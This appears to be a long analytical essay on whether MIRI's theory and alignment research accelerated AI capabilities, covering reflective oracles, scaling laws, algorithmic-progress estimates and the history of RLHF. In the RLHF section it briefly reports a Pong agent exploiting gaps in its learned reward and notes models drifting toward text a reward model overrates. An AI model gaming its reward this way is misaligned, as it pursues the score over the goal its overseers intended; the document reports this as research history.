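This is a measured improvement to a language model that draws partly on a MIRI-supported paper from 2019, so it deserves to be taken seriously. But the paper seems to have contributed mainly a name and the distinction between the optimiser that trains a network and one that training creates. The mathematics extends the Google team's earlier work on how transformers can solve regression problems. Garnelo and Czarnecki had also proposed a closely related layer, called an "intention layer", and another group produced a variant of the mesa-layer at about the same time as *MesaNet*. Without the 2019 paper, the layer would probably have appeared at nearly the same time under a different name. It is hard to rule out, though, that the paper's concept drew researchers towards a question they would otherwise have ignored.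 Even then, the result was a research model of modest size, and the team did not report using the layer in a product.

### From reflective oracles to Google

The best case for real uptake of MIRI's mathematics starts with programs that predict each other. If program A simulates program B while B simulates A, neither ever finishes. *Reflective Oracles* (2015), by Benya Fallenstein, Jessica Taylor and Paul Christiano, avoids this loop with an oracle, an imaginary device that reports whether a given program M's chance of returning 1 exceeds a given number p. M can itself consult the oracle.

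Suppose a machine M asks the oracle whether its own chance of returning 1 is greater than one half, then does the opposite of what the answer implies. A firm yes makes M return 0 and a firm no makes it return 1, so both answers are wrong. To avoid this paradox, the oracle may answer at random when the true probability is exactly p, the threshold in the question. If it answers yes half the time, M returns 1 with probability exactly one half, and neither answer counts as an error. Provably, some oracle can answer all such questions consistently.

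*A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (2016), by Jan Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein, applied the idea to learning. A Bayesian learner starts with a set of hypotheses and shifts probability towards those that predict well. The usual guarantee that its predictions become accurate requires it to have given the truth some probability at the start, the "grain of truth". This is difficult when the world contains other learners, because an ideal learner that considers every computable world is not itself computable, so its hypotheses leave out any world that contains another learner like it. If the hypotheses are machines that can consult a reflective oracle, they include the learner's own behaviour and so can cover worlds that contain similar learners.

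Google's *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* builds on both results. It starts from AIXI, an ideal agent devised by Marcus Hutter, one of the paper's co-authors. AIXI considers every computable environment and gives more weight to those with shorter programs, but the agent itself is not part of these environments. Meulemans and colleagues instead have the agent consider whole universes that contain it, so that it predicts its own actions as well as its observations.

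As a result, the agent treats its own choices as evidence about what similar agents will do. Let K(x) be the length of the shortest program for x. The similarity between an agent and its surroundings, which may include other agents, is then roughly

K(agent) + K(surroundings) − K(both together).

Describing two copies of a program takes hardly more space than describing one, so this number is large for copies. Universes that contain similar agents have shorter descriptions than they otherwise would, so the agent gives them more weight. In the twin prisoner's dilemma, it expects its copy to do as it does, so it cooperates. The team proved that, under certain conditions, such agents settle into a new kind of equilibrium in which each responds as well as it can given its own beliefs.

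The Google team relies on MIRI's mathematics but took up only part of what MIRI had published. The team calls the reflective oracle a "landmark mathematical construction" and cites "Embedded Agency" for the problem it wants to solve. A footnote credits a post on the Alignment Forum, a website for alignment research, with indicating one of the results at about the same time. The team discusses functional decision theory mainly to show that it can get similar behaviour without logical counterfactuals, and it bases its agent on evidential decision theory, an older rival. It does not cite logical induction or infra-Bayesianism, a framework that MIRI had picked out in 2020 as some of its most interesting public work. The omission of infra-Bayesianism is odd because the framework is meant for reasoners whose hypotheses may not include the truth, and the team expects any practical version of its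 agent to be in that position.

The theory does not appear to have affected any deployed system. Its agents are incomputable, and they can predict each other consistently only if they all consult the same oracle. Approximating this kind of prediction with neural networks remains a major open problem, according to the paper. The paper also notes that today's large models resemble its agents in predicting both observations and actions, but engineers built those models first, without the theory.

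The same team has since trained small networks to play 100 rounds of the prisoner's dilemma (Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues, 2026, *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*). Each network played half its games against another learner and half against simple opponents with random strategies, without being told which was which. One of the two training methods was new and was inspired by the 2025 theory. In each round it favours moves that the network predicts will score well, and it then retrains the network on the resulting games.

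Networks trained this way learned to cooperate, but so did networks trained with a standard method from 2016. When the researchers removed the random opponents, or gave the networks their opponents' identities, the networks learned to defect. The cooperation therefore seems to come from the mixture of unidentified opponents, and the theory contributed little to the result.

Other recent work on reflective oracles remains theoretical, and engineers can't yet apply it. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025), which Leike and Taylor wrote with Hutter and Cole Wyeth, extends the 2016 result to a wide class of games, including ones whose rules the players don't know. It uses an oracle that a program can approximate by revising its answers until they settle, although the program can't detect when they have settled. *Solomonoff Induction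 with Reflective Oracles* (2026) applies the oracles to an idealised method of prediction that favours short programs.

### Whether the public results are a fair sample

MIRI may have published these results because they were harmless. Soares quotes Anna Salamon, a MIRI board member, as saying that the institute "tried paranoidly" to make sure logical induction was not dangerous before releasing it, and that it did something similar with timeless decision theory, a forerunner of functional decision theory. In 2020 MIRI warned that its public work was generally "unrepresentative of our research as a whole".

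Screening could make the comparison worthless. Suppose 10 of 100 results could speed up AI, and MIRI can recognise all ten. If it publishes 20 of the others and keeps the remaining 80 private, outsiders will find nothing dangerous in the published work, even though one in eight of the private results is dangerous.

Soares's remark that the private work was "contiguous" with the public work only partly answers this. It concerns the questions and the style of thinking, and research can share both yet differ in how useful it is to a company. The private programme also involved software and experiments, whereas logical induction, as Salamon put it, had "no practical engineering at all". This difference matters because the mesa-layer became useful for language models only after engineers found a way to run it efficiently. Even without any screening, the private work was probably somewhat closer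 to practical use than the public theory.

There are two reasons to think the screening did not distort the sample much. First, reflective oracles and logical induction date from 2015 and 2016, when MIRI still published by default. MIRI checked at least logical induction for danger, but there is no public sign that it held back a comparable theorem in those years. Second, the later work went through a stricter filter but still includes *Risks from Learned Optimization*, which is close to one of the private programme's questions, how to limit the optimisation inside an optimiser.

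Second, screening removes only the dangers people can recognise. If Soares was right that nobody can trace in advance where an insight will lead, MIRI's checks would have caught results with an obvious use and missed those that might lead indirectly to new capabilities. The published theory would then be a reasonable sample for judging the indirect danger, the kind he stressed. If he was wrong and MIRI could reliably recognise dangerous results, it could have checked far more of its work and released what passed.

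The public record is therefore fairly good evidence that more theory of the same kind would have done little to speed up AI by now. It is weaker evidence about the private software and about slower effects. Reflective oracles took ten years to reach a Google paper, and theory may still contribute to a later advance.

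## What the gains in language models since 2018 were made of

The language models that companies sell have improved enormously since 2018 while using almost nothing from MIRI's published theory. If the gains came mostly from spending more on known methods, the lack of a theory of agency was not holding developers back. But if they came from a series of deep insights, one might reasonably fear that another insight from MIRI would have sped up progress.

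### From GPT-2 to the frontier of late 2026

OpenAI released GPT-2 in February 2019, three months after MIRI announced its policy. It had 1.5 billion parameters and learned from about 40 gigabytes of web text. GPT-3 followed in 2020, with 175 billion parameters and about 300 billion tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and predicts. Training takes roughly six arithmetic operations per parameter per token, so GPT-3 needed about

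6 × (1.75 × 10¹¹) × (3 × 10¹¹) ≈ 3 × 10²³ operations.

Training GPT-3 probably took more than a hundred times as much compute as training GPT-2. The design of the network hardly changed. GPT-3 could pick up a new task from a few examples in its input, which GPT-2 did badly, and this improvement came almost entirely from greater size and more data.

Later gains had more varied sources. ChatGPT, released in late 2022, owed much of its usefulness to RLHF, which OpenAI applied after pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text. GPT-4 (2023) again used far more computation. DeepSeek-V3, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in December 2024, changed the architecture. It is a "mixture of experts", a network with many sub-networks and a small router that picks a few of them for each token, so it uses only 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters at a time. DeepSeek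 also saved money through engineering, for instance by doing much of the arithmetic with 8-bit numbers. It trained the model on 14.8 trillion tokens, which by the same rule of thumb took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, some ten times the figure for GPT-3.

In September 2024 OpenAI introduced o1, a reasoning model that works through a problem in writing before it answers, so using more computation at the time of use improves its answers. *AI software progress*, a running list of findings by Epoch AI, a research group that measures AI trends, includes an estimate that reasoning models were as big an improvement as the transformer on some benchmarks. It also includes an analysis that GPT-5 (2025) took less training computation than GPT-4.5, released earlier that year, because OpenAI focused on post-training, the training that follows pretraining, on a smaller model. This is evidence that progress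 that year did not come only from making models larger.

By September 2026 GPT-6 Astra led Epoch AI's index of model capabilities with 166 points, two ahead of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. Developers now publish little about what goes into such models, so Google's account of Gemini 4 Argon is useful. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) found "no significant end-to-end acceleration" in AI research. It also found that AI has automated some components of the work while humans remain involved. According to Decrypt's news story *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026), Google's internal capability index had risen at a steady rate, and Argon scored above the trend. Google credited the extra gain to more computation and organizational investment. AI wrote most of Google's production code, but a human still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes.

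Six weeks later, Google DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, gave a different emphasis in an interview with the *Financial Times*. According to the summary in *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself* (Faisal, 2026), he called AI's help in building its successors a major factor in both the quality of the Gemini 4 models and the speed of their release. Google had released four of them between October 13 and November 18. Both accounts could be true, since AI might help with design, tuning and debugging while some other step still limits the overall pace. A company also has more reason to announce that AI research is accelerating in an interview with a financial newspaper than in a safety report. A new theory of minds or goals played no part in either account.

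### What the scaling laws say

In 2020 a team at OpenAI led by Jared Kaplan and Sam McCandlish published *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*. They trained many transformers of different sizes and found that the loss fell along a smooth curve as they added parameters, data or computation. When they spent computation C efficiently, the loss L followed approximately

L ∝ C^(−0.05).

Ten times the computation cuts the loss by about 11%, because 10^(−0.05) is about 0.89. The trend held over many orders of magnitude, and small reductions in loss went along with large differences in what a model could do. The network's shape, such as its depth relative to its width, mattered little within a wide range.

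Kaplan and colleagues also advised developers how to spend a larger budget. With ten times the computation, they should make the model about 5.4 times larger and use only 1.9 times more data. A team at DeepMind under Jordan Hoffmann revised this advice in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022). They fitted the loss of a model with N parameters and D tokens of training data as

L = 1.69 + 406.4 / N^0.34 + 410.7 / D^0.28.

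The first term is the loss that would remain with unlimited resources, because text can't be predicted perfectly. The second is the penalty for a model that is too small, and the third is the penalty for too little data. Hoffmann and colleagues concluded that parameters and data should grow in equal proportion, so with ten times the compute, each should grow by a factor of about 3.2.

DeepMind's Gopher had 280 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens. Its size penalty in the formula is 0.05 and its data penalty is 0.25, so it was trained on too little data for its size. DeepMind's Chinchilla used about as much training compute but had 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens. Its penalties are 0.08 and 0.16, which lowers the predicted loss from 1.99 to 1.94. Chinchilla did better than Gopher on most tests although it was a quarter of the size.

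A company can use either formula without knowing what its model has learned. The formulas predict a model's average error on text, but they don't directly predict which abilities will appear. They made investing in an expensive model less risky, because a company could estimate its average error from cheap models before paying for it.

### Dividing the credit

Researchers usually measure software improvements by how much training computation they save, so a method that needs a third as much counts as a threefold gain. "Software" here includes both algorithms and data, although most of the literature calls improvements in either "algorithmic progress".

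The best-known estimate, about 3× a year, comes from *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024), in which Anson Ho and colleagues fitted a statistical model to hundreds of language models. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), by researchers at Epoch AI and Google DeepMind, places models and tests on one numerical scale to compare models that never took the same test. Its main estimate is 6×. *The Price of Progress* (2025) uses the prices users pay. It looks only at open models, to remove the effects of competition, and finds about 3× after dividing out the falling price of hardware. The highest range comes from MIRI, whose newer governance work includes measuring AI progress. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* tracks the cheapest model to reach each level of capability over time. In February 2026 Ho reviewed the evidence in Epoch AI's *The least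 understood driver of AI progress* and gave a personal guess of 10×.

| Estimate | Yearly gain | Range given | What it is about |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues (2024) | 3× | 1.5× to 64× | Pretraining |
| *The Price of Progress* | 3× | | Prices for using open models |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | 6× | 2× to 50× | Mostly pretraining |
| Ho's guess for Epoch AI | 10× | 2× to 50× | All training |
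| MIRI | | 16× to 60× | Matching a level already reached |

*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) compares two of the 3× estimates with a guess of 4× by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. All three imply that the computation required halves every six to eight months. Their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because one figure is about training, another is about prices and the third is an executive's impression. The older statistical estimate also assumed that every laboratory had equally good software at any given time. Parker Whitfill has argued that correcting for this might lower the estimate by nearly a factor of ten.

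A single year's growth shows what these numbers imply. The training computation of notable models has grown about 4.1× a year. If software improved by 3× in the same year, the combined effect was like having 4.1 × 3 = 12.3 times the computation. Because the two factors multiply, the fair way to divide the credit is by their logarithms, which add:

- computation: log₁₀ 4.1 = 0.61, or 56% of the total
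- software: log₁₀ 3 = 0.48, or 44% of the total

With Ho's guess of 10× for software, the shares become 38% for computation and 62% for software. Software's share is 33% at the low end of Ho's range and 73% at the high end. Software may well have contributed more than half of the progress since 2018, so the common claim that this progress came mostly from bigger computers is not secure.

### A few old ideas at larger scale

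In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) looked for the source of the gains between 2012 and 2023, which Ho and colleagues had put at 22,000-fold. Gundlach's team swapped individual components of a small modern transformer for older versions and measured how much more computation the network needed to reach the same loss. Most swaps increased the computation needed by less than a factor of two. The gains also overlapped. Multiplying the individual effects, including the change from older networks to the transformer, gives a 21.7-fold gain, but the team measured a combined gain of only 7.9-fold.

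They then compared the transformer with the LSTM, the leading type of language network before 2017, and found that the transformer's advantage grew with the amount of compute. Epoch AI interprets the results as a 6.3-fold saving in compute at 10¹⁵ operations and a 26-fold saving at 3 × 10¹⁶. Improvements to the transformer after 2017 helped by about the same factor at every size tested.

Extending these trends to the budgets of 2023, Gundlach and colleagues could account for a gain of 3,360× over the LSTM. It breaks down as follows:

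| Change | Gain | Share on a log scale |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM to transformer | 352× | 72% |
| Hoffmann's balance of size and data in place of Kaplan's | 3.7× | 16% |
| Everything else they counted | about 2.6× | 12% |

If this is right, most of the measured algorithmic progress after 2018 was the growing benefit of a design that Google published in 2017, before MIRI's announcement. Companies got that benefit by buying more computation, so even the gains credited to software were partly due to scaling.

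The reconstruction has serious weaknesses. The LSTM experiments stopped below 10¹⁷ operations, but the conclusion concerns models at about 10²³, so the team had to extend its curves by at least five orders of magnitude. The team also left out post-training and did not test improvements in data. Epoch AI points out that models improved in the year before February 2026 without much growth in training computation, which scaling up an old design can't explain.

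Better data probably explains a good part of the gain in training efficiency. GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 appeared almost six years apart, and a gain of 10× a year would make the later model's training about a million times more efficient. The two networks look fairly similar, but their training data differed greatly. Developers moved from raw web pages to text that they had filtered, rewritten or generated, and companies now spend billions of dollars on data. Developers can also use distillation, in which a small model learns from the outputs of a large one. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of the larger model's performance with 3% of the training computation. That 3% leaves out the computation used to train the larger model, so it overstates the saving.

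Dependence on scale also affects how much harm a leaked idea could do. The usual model treats capability as the product of algorithms and computation, so a better algorithm helps everyone in proportion. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) rejects this as a description of the record so far and examines an extreme alternative, in which better algorithms help only as long as there is enough training computation to exploit them. In that case, even a brilliant idea from a small institute would be useless to most readers, but the few who could use it would be the frontier companies that MIRI was worried about.

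### What kind of insight the transformer was

Progress over the last eight years came from ideas as well as scaling. The added computation would have achieved much less without the transformer and reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards for its actions and which developers now use heavily after pretraining. But for the argument about secrecy, it matters whether these insights resembled the ones MIRI was keeping private.

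The transformer does not. The Google team behind it, whose paper was *Attention Is All You Need* (2017), was working on machine translation. An LSTM reads a sentence in order and cannot process the fiftieth word until it has finished the forty-ninth, which leaves most of a modern chip idle. In a transformer, each token produces three lists of numbers called a query, a key and a value. The network compares each token's query with the keys of the others, turns the matches into weights, and takes the weighted average of the values. In symbols this is

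softmax(QKᵀ / √d) V,

where Q, K and V hold the queries, keys and values of all the tokens, d is the length of a key, and softmax turns scores into weights that add up to one. A chip can make all these comparisons at once, since they are one large matrix multiplication.

The team judged the design by the quality of its translations and the cost of training. Their insight concerned how to move information through a network and keep hardware busy. It involved no account of goals, beliefs or choice, and it is hard to see how a better theory of agency could have helped. In 2018 Soares gave matrix multiplication as his example of something a harmless theory would not speed up.

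Reinforcement learning is a more awkward case for anyone who thinks theories of agency are irrelevant. It has one. In the 1950s the mathematician Richard Bellman described how an ideal decision-maker should value its situation. If s is the current state of the world, a an action, r the immediate reward and s′ the state that follows, then

V(s) = maxₐ [ r(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) V(s′) ].

The value of a state is the highest achievable sum of the immediate reward and the expected value of the next state, which is multiplied by γ, a number slightly below one, so that distant rewards count for less. Methods derived from this abstract theory of rational choice helped to train commercial language models about sixty years later, which is a good example of the slow, indirect influence that Soares feared.

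The example supports the fear less well when one looks at what developers actually do. Much of the reinforcement learning in language models uses a simpler recipe, which Ronald Williams published in 1992. The model produces an answer, a grader gives it a score r, and the developer compares the score with a typical score b. The update is then

θ → θ + η (r − b) ∇ log p(answer),

which makes answers that beat the typical score more likely and the others less likely. The developer needs a grader, but not a definition of a goal or a model of the world. Soares had described the same thing in 2018 as hill-climbing.

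Bellman's theory also assumes that the agent stands outside the world it acts on. MIRI considered that assumption a fundamental flaw and spent years trying to remove it. Frontier developers kept the textbook version and made rapid progress with it. Their success suggests that the lack of MIRI's corrections was not what limited capabilities between 2018 and 2026, though a finished correction might still have been useful.

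*The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence* (2026) offers a general reason why theory mattered so little. In most sciences, researchers use a measure of success to judge their results, but AI developers can also train a system directly on the measure and iterate rapidly, which practical and ethical limits prevent in medicine. They can therefore raise the score without a mature theory of what they have built. The field learned to make progress without the conceptual clarity that MIRI called deconfusion, which arrives later, if at all.

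Frontier laboratories were also not obviously short of ideas. According to Epoch AI, Alex Paino, who helped pretrain GPT-4.5, has described many innovations that look good at small scale but disappoint at large scale. When testing an idea properly requires a large training run, laboratories are limited by how many ideas they can test, so another speculative proposal from outside would have been one of many waiting to be tested.

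### The safety team that helped push scaling

So far this is reassuring about MIRI's theory, but less so about alignment researchers in general, because some of them did a lot to bring about the scaling.

In a recorded conversation among Anthropic's founders that the company published in December 2024, Dario Amodei, who had led research at OpenAI, said that the "whole reason" for scaling up the language models was that the existing ones were not smart enough for RLHF, an alignment technique, to work on top of them. Chris Olah added that the scaling work took place within the safety team Amodei had started at OpenAI. Olah said the team thought that forecasting AI trends would help people take both the team and the problem of safety seriously, and Amodei agreed.

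The founders gave this account after starting a company known for safety, and they had an obvious interest in remembering their motives this way. "The whole reason" can't be true of OpenAI as a whole, where other researchers believed in large models for their own sake and the company needed a product. But the authorship fits the founders' account. The 2020 scaling-laws paper had ten authors, including Kaplan, McCandlish, Amodei and Tom Brown, who went on to co-found Anthropic. Brown was also the first author of the GPT-3 paper.

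It seems plausible that models of GPT-3's class arrived between several months and two years sooner because of them. Others were already doing similar work. Researchers at Baidu had reported smooth power laws for several kinds of network in 2017. After GPT-2, with its 1.5 billion parameters, Nvidia trained a model with 8 billion, Google one with 11 billion and Microsoft one with 17 billion, all before GPT-3 came out. Someone would have reached GPT-3's 175 billion eventually. But GPT-3 was ten times the size of Microsoft's model of a few months earlier, and other developers took about another year to produce their first models of similar size, even with GPT-3 as proof that the expense was worthwhile. The effect on later models was probably smaller, since competitors had strong reasons to catch up.

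Even the low end of that range is far more than the few days Christiano guessed for his own work on RLHF and early language models, and far more than anyone could attribute to logical induction or reflective oracles. So researchers who care about alignment can speed up capabilities, and the most consequential example may be a set of curves they fitted partly to warn people.

If OpenAI had kept the scaling laws secret, its own staff would still have used them to plan GPT-3, and competitors would have learned most of what they needed to know from GPT-3's release. Without the paper, other laboratories might have had to spend some months on their own measurements, but they might also have avoided a mistake, because Kaplan's advice put too little weight on data. Later researchers traced the error to small test models and to the way the team counted parameters and scheduled its training runs. Gundlach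 and colleagues caution that nobody knows how many developers followed that advice, but any who did would have wasted computation until 2022.

To prevent the speed-up, the safety team would have had to not build the large model, or persuade OpenAI to keep it secret. A rule against publishing results does not cover either step. MIRI's own rule was even less relevant, since none of these researchers worked there.

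### Did public warnings start the race?

A separate accusation concerns what MIRI's founder said in public. *Relitigating the Race to Build Friendly AI*, a forum post by a long-standing critic of the institute's strategy, argues that MIRI's early plan to build its own safe superintelligence predictably inspired DeepMind (founded in 2010) and OpenAI (founded in 2015) to join the race.

The best-known support for the accusation comes from Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, who wrote on Twitter in February 2023 that Yudkowsky had done more to accelerate AGI than anyone else. He said Yudkowsky had interested many people in the subject, helped DeepMind get funding when few respectable people discussed AGI, and been "critical in the decision to start openai". Altman was teasing a prominent critic and did not explain how the influence worked, so the post is poor evidence of how much influence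 Yudkowsky had.

What Altman wrote in 2015 is more informative. In a February blog post, he called the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* the best thing he had seen on the dangers of AI. In a May email to Elon Musk, later made public in court proceedings, he wrote that humanity almost certainly could not be stopped from developing AI, and that it would be "good for someone other than Google to do it first". Altman had evidently absorbed the warnings about AI and concluded that he should build it himself. But the warnings came from several people, and Google's purchase of DeepMind in 2014 had given them a specific company to worry about.

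DeepMind's origins are harder to attribute to a warning. The post cites an article's claim that Shane Legg, a DeepMind co-founder, learned of the idea of AGI from a talk Yudkowsky gave in 2000. In a 2023 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Legg traced his expectations about AGI to Ray Kurzweil's book *The Age of Spiritual Machines*, which he read around 2001. He may have heard the talk first and found the book more convincing. Either way, Yudkowsky was not warning anyone in 2000, when he still wanted to speed AI up.

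Yudkowsky's most concrete contribution was introducing DeepMind's founders to the investor Peter Thiel, who became an early backer. It is unclear why Yudkowsky made the introduction. It may have mattered a good deal to a young company with an unfashionable aim, though Thiel was already interested in the subject and the founders might have found other funding.

One reply to the post separates MIRI's plan to build a safe AI from Yudkowsky's public efforts to make people take superintelligence seriously. The commenter doubts that Demis Hassabis, another of DeepMind's founders, started the company to beat MIRI, and guesses that he expected MIRI not to build anything powerful. DeepMind's very different technical approach fits this guess. The commenter finds it more plausible that the public talk brought AGI closer, but notes that it also helped create the field of alignment research. This seems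 the better reading of the evidence, because Altman's statements concern attention, funding and the decision to compete, and mention no technical result from MIRI.

The size of the effect remains very uncertain. Yudkowsky had no obvious influence on Google's own deep-learning group, whose work led to the transformer. Without OpenAI, however, Google might have been slower to build ever larger language models from the transformer and sell them. Anyone who gives OpenAI much of the credit for the pace of progress since 2019 should also give some to the warnings.

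MIRI's policy could not have prevented any of this. It came eight years after DeepMind's founding and three years after OpenAI's. An earlier version would have made little difference, because the policy restricted research results, and investors can become interested in superintelligence without them. To prevent that interest, Yudkowsky would have had to stop telling people that superintelligence was possible and would matter enormously, which would also have kept him from warning them about it.

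## Reinforcement learning from human feedback

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) has the strongest claim of any published alignment method to have sped up capabilities. The scaling laws and the public warnings also came from people who worried about AI, but they aren't alignment techniques. Researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind published the modern version of RLHF in 2017 as a way to give AI systems goals that nobody can write down as a formula. OpenAI used it to train ChatGPT five years later.

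### How the method works

Nobody can write a formula for a helpful reply, but most people can say which of two replies they like better. RLHF turns such comparisons into a score, then trains a model to raise it. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, described how OpenAI used the method to make InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, out of GPT-3:

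1. Contractors wrote good answers to prompts, and OpenAI trained GPT-3 to imitate them. This is supervised fine-tuning, and it used about 13,000 prompts.
2. For about 33,000 prompts, contractors ranked between four and nine of the model's answers from best to worst. OpenAI trained a second network, the reward model, to predict their choices.
3. The language model answered about 31,000 prompts, the reward model scored each answer, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm called PPO adjusted the language model to score higher.

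Ranking nine answers settles 36 pairs at once, since 9 × 8 / 2 = 36. The reward model gives each answer a number r, and the probability that a person prefers answer A to answer B depends only on the difference between their numbers:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)).

The reward model uses the difference between two answers' scores to predict which one a person will prefer, just as chess ratings predict the winner of a game. If it scores A at 2 and B at 1, it gives a 73% chance that the person prefers A. The loss for each pair is −log P, where P is the probability the model gave to the person's choice. In this example, the loss is 0.31 if the person chooses A and 1.31 if they choose B. Gradient descent on this loss raises the scores of answers that people choose and lowers the scores of those they reject.

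In the third step, the language model does not simply maximise the reward. For a prompt x and an answer y, it maximises the average of

r(x, y) − β log [π(y|x) / π₀(y|x)],

where π(y|x) is the probability that the model now gives to the answer, π₀(y|x) is the probability it gave after supervised fine-tuning, and β sets the strength of the penalty for drifting away. If β is 0.1 and an answer has become 20 times as likely as before, the penalty is 0.1 × log 20, or about 0.3 points of reward. Without this penalty, the language model could drift towards strange text that the reward model happens to score highly, because the reward model is reliable only for answers like those that people ranked. OpenAI also added a term that rewards the model for continuing to predict ordinary web text, because RLHF had made it worse at some standard tests.

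### From backflips to InstructGPT

In the first experiments, described in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) trained simulated robots and Atari players rather than language models. The agents learned without seeing the score, from contractors who watched pairs of one- to two-second video clips and chose the better clip. On the robot tasks, 700 comparisons were enough to nearly match ordinary reinforcement learning with the true score. The team also used 900 comparisons, which took a person less than an hour, to teach a one-legged robot to do backflips, a task for which it is unclear how to write a reward by hand.

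The Atari results were mixed. With 5,500 human comparisons, the system did better than a standard method on the driving game Enduro, because people gave credit for progress towards passing other cars. It never got past the first level of Q*bert, perhaps because short clips of that game are confusing. When the team collected comparisons only at the start of training on Pong, the system sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score, so it played endless rallies. It was exploiting a gap between the learned reward and the aim of the game, the same kind of failure that the drift penalty later guarded against.

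The idea of learning from human comparisons predates 2017. Christiano and colleagues cited about a dozen earlier papers on reinforcement learning from human ratings or rankings, and said their algorithm followed the same basic approach as work by Riad Akrour and others from 2012 and 2014. Their main contribution was making the approach work with deep networks at a practical price. They put the cost of an Atari run at about $25 for computing and $36 for labour at the US minimum wage.

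Applying the method to language models took years. By Christiano's account, he had written about the idea in 2015, and a mid-2017 prototype using an older type of language network did not look promising enough to scale up. Geoffrey Irving then started a larger team at OpenAI, and the team finished its first version for language models in 2019. Christiano took over when Irving left for DeepMind, and Ryan Lowe eventually led the work to put the method into OpenAI's products. ChatGPT came out in November 2022, nearly five and a half years after the Atari paper.

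### What the raters' preference measured

In the InstructGPT paper's best-known result, raters preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter model to those of the original 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. *InstructGPT, and the arrival of RLHF*, an early reaction, recommended the work even to people who cared only about capabilities, because it achieved "equal performance" with about a hundred times fewer parameters.

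That reading goes too far, because the raters judged which answer they liked. OpenAI used a screening test to choose about 40 contractors, who compared answers to prompts from its customers. More than half of these prompts asked for open-ended writing or brainstorming, and only about 18% asked for classification or answers to questions. The original GPT-3 often failed such prompts even though it could do the task. When a prompt in French asked for a story about a time-travelling frog, InstructGPT wrote the story, but GPT-3 produced more writing prompts in French, which is a reasonable way to continue a web page that starts with one.

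The result therefore measures how well each model did what a customer wanted. It does not show that the small model knew as much or reasoned as well. RLHF made the models worse on several public tests of reading and translation, and the extra term for web text only partly reversed the decline. On a test of truthfulness, the 1.3-billion-parameter model did slightly worse than a GPT-3 model of the same size.

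The preference for InstructGPT held even among contractors who had produced none of the training data, and on prompts that customers had written for the original GPT-3. At full size, raters preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 85% of the time, and 71% of the time when OpenAI first gave GPT-3 some examples of good answers. A careful prompt could therefore recover part of the gain without further training.

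In *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023) estimated how much more training computation a model without RLHF would need to do as well as one with it. For InstructGPT, they estimated more than 3,900 times as much on instruction following, more than 130 times on some other language tests, and no gain on many others. They ran no experiments and had little confidence in any single estimate. But the range explains much of the later argument, because RLHF looks like a huge advance on instruction following, the task that mattered most to a company selling a chatbot, and like no advance on many other tasks.

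RLHF also took little computation. GPT-3 took 3,640 petaflop/s-days to train (one is a day's work at a million billion operations per second). The largest InstructGPT took 5 for supervised fine-tuning and 60 for reinforcement learning, together under 2% of GPT-3's figure. Ouyang and colleagues concluded that spending more on alignment was a better investment than training larger models, at least for their customers' uses. Safety researchers meant this as good news, since companies would have little reason to skip alignment. Publishing it also showed every company how to get a better product for very little money.

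### The dispute over ChatGPT

In early 2023, two months after ChatGPT's release, Christiano defended his work on RLHF in an essay on the Alignment Forum. He argued that RLHF was not yet very important to companies' revenue, because supervised training on good examples worked nearly as well and cruder fixes could deal with many obvious problems. He also argued that others would have developed RLHF once it mattered commercially.

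Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, was Christiano's main critic in the comments on the essay. Habryka wrote that RLHF was roughly the only difference between GPT-3 and ChatGPT, and credited it with most of ChatGPT's success. He estimated that ChatGPT had added about $10 billion to investment in AI capabilities by starting a race between Google and Microsoft and raising OpenAI's value.

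Christiano replied that the underlying model had improved a lot since GPT-3. He thought ChatGPT took off mainly because OpenAI had trained it to talk directly to ordinary users, made it easy to try, and released it to a public that had not noticed how good language models already were. He thought a ChatGPT trained only to imitate good dialogues would have had much the same effect. Another commenter agreed that a free and convenient chat window explained most of the excitement. A third disagreed, having tried to talk to an earlier OpenAI model and found it much worse than ChatGPT.

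The InstructGPT experiments bear on this disagreement because they included a model trained with only the supervised step. Raters preferred the full RLHF model to this one 73% of the time at the same size, so it is hard to say that the supervised model did "nearly as well". But the supervised model was much better than GPT-3. OpenAI had also trained versions of GPT-3 on two public collections of tasks, and these beat plain GPT-3 but won only 27% and 30% of their comparisons with the supervised model. Supervised training seems to have improved the model about as much as reinforcement learning then did. This suggests that RLHF deserves a good share of the credit for the change in behaviour, but not most of it.

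Habryka had a more specific reason to think RLHF was commercially necessary. Earlier chatbots had embarrassed their owners by saying offensive things, and he thought supervised training gave developers too little control over this. Christiano thought the main problem with earlier chatbots was that their models were weak. The InstructGPT paper gives Habryka's argument little support. Of the models the paper compared, the supervised one was the least toxic on prompts likely to draw out toxic text, though its answers were also the least popular. When asked for toxic text, InstructGPT produced far more than GPT-3 did. RLHF had made the model more obedient, but OpenAI still had to decide what it should refuse.

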